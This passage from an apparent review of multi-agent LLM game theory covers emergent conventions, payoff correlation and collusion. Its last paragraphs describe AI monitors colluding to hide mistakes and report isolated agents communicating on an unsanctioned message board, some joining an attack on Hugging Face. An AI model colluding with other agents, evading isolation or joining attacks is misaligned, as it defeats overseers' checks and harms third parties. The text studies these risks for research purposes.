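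Agents can also develop a convention without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and didn't know they were part of a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. It took longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. Populations of 200 needed about the same number of rounds.

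This is much faster than the searches in large random games, partly because the game is regular. When a letter works with one partner, the agent learns something about all its other partners, whereas in most random games every payoff is drawn anew when a single agent switches its action.

Memory also helped the agents escape the loop in which two players who best-respond simultaneously keep swapping actions. When there were only two letters, an agent that failed to match nearly always switched to its partner's letter, and if both agents switched, they failed again. But Llama 3.1's choice probabilities imply that the pair would match about 53% of the time after a second failure.

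Populations favored some conventions over others that were equally good. In the tests with two letters, single agents showed no clear preference on their first move, but populations settled on one letter much more often than the other. So testing agents one at a time wouldn't show which equilibrium a group will reach.

### Agents that differ from the rest

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. In a pure equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its action alone, but a small group that changes together and never changes back may still overturn the equilibrium.

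A single unusual agent can also prevent a good outcome. In the catastrophe game, if every member of a group contributes exactly the fair share until one stops in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and the group misses its target. A group whose members had contributed more than necessary could still reach it. Theories with interchangeable agents can therefore overestimate how robust an outcome is, although diversity can also help, for example by keeping agents from all crowding onto the same server.

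### Whether any experiment varied the correlation

None of these experiments was designed to vary ρ while keeping the rest of the game the same. In the convention game, paired agents always got the same payoff, so ρ was 1. In the four dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, ρ over all outcomes is about −0.80 for the prisoner's dilemma, −0.55 for the traveller's dilemma, −0.52 for the trust game and −0.33 for the public-goods game. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, where ρ is lowest, but the games also differ in their actions, number of players and familiarity to the models.

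*FAIRGAME* (2025) also compared different kinds of games, using prisoner's dilemmas of varying strength and battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which both agents want to match but prefer different equilibria. The coordination game has a ρ of 0.88.

Huynh and colleagues came closest to testing ρ, because changing the risk that a shortfall leads to catastrophe also changes ρ. With no risk, each player's payoff depends only on its own contributions, so ρ is 0 if all players contribute at random. By a rough calculation, ρ rises to about 0.4 at a risk of 50% and 0.85 at 100%, because everyone loses together in a catastrophe. Most models contributed about the same regardless of the risk. But a higher risk also changes the best response, so this isn't a clean test of ρ.

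Benchmarks with many small games could provide a better test of how payoff correlations affect AI agents' behavior. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes TMGBench, which tests models on 144 two-agent games with two actions each. Two agents can rank four outcomes without ties in 144 ways, if we ignore the order of rows and columns. These games range from identical to opposite rankings, so researchers could sort the results by rank correlation. But two-agent games wouldn't show what happens in large populations, where the theory predicts that even tiny correlations have large effects.

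### Agreement that harms outsiders

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, as with the two driving models. Conflict means that agents whose goals partly overlap reach a Pareto-inefficient outcome. By this definition, two agents that cycle forever in a zero-sum game are not in conflict, because no outcome of such a game is Pareto-inefficient. Collusion means that agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

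ρ can't reveal collusion, because it compares the agents only with one another. Many German petrol stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. The sellers did better together, but at their customers' expense. The methods that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Two sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war, just as two agents can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a mediator or contract could serve the same purpose.

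Agreement among agents also makes stronger opposition to outsiders possible. Suppose every pair of n agents has payoff correlation ρ, and each agent's payoff has correlation −τ with an outsider's. If all payoffs have variance 1, the agents' average payoff has variance (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n and covariance −τ with the outsider's payoff. No correlation can be below −1, so

τ ≤ √((1 + (n−1)ρ)/n).

For a thousand agents with independent payoffs, τ can be at most 0.03, so no outsider can be strongly opposed to every one of them. The limit rises to 0.11 if a shared term has a weight of 0.1 in each agent's payoff, to 0.71 at ρ = 0.5, and to 1 if all the agents want the same thing. The agents can all be strongly opposed to the same people only if they agree closely with each other, though such agreement doesn't make them hostile to outsiders.

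The agents' principals may be among those who lose out. Carichon and colleagues warn that agents that coordinate efficiently on a task may serve the values of one dominant party. Some safety methods also depend on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one system checks another's work. If both systems come to benefit from hiding mistakes, a higher ρ makes the check less reliable.

Agents may also cooperate when their developer meant to keep them apart. According to the AI evaluator METR (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
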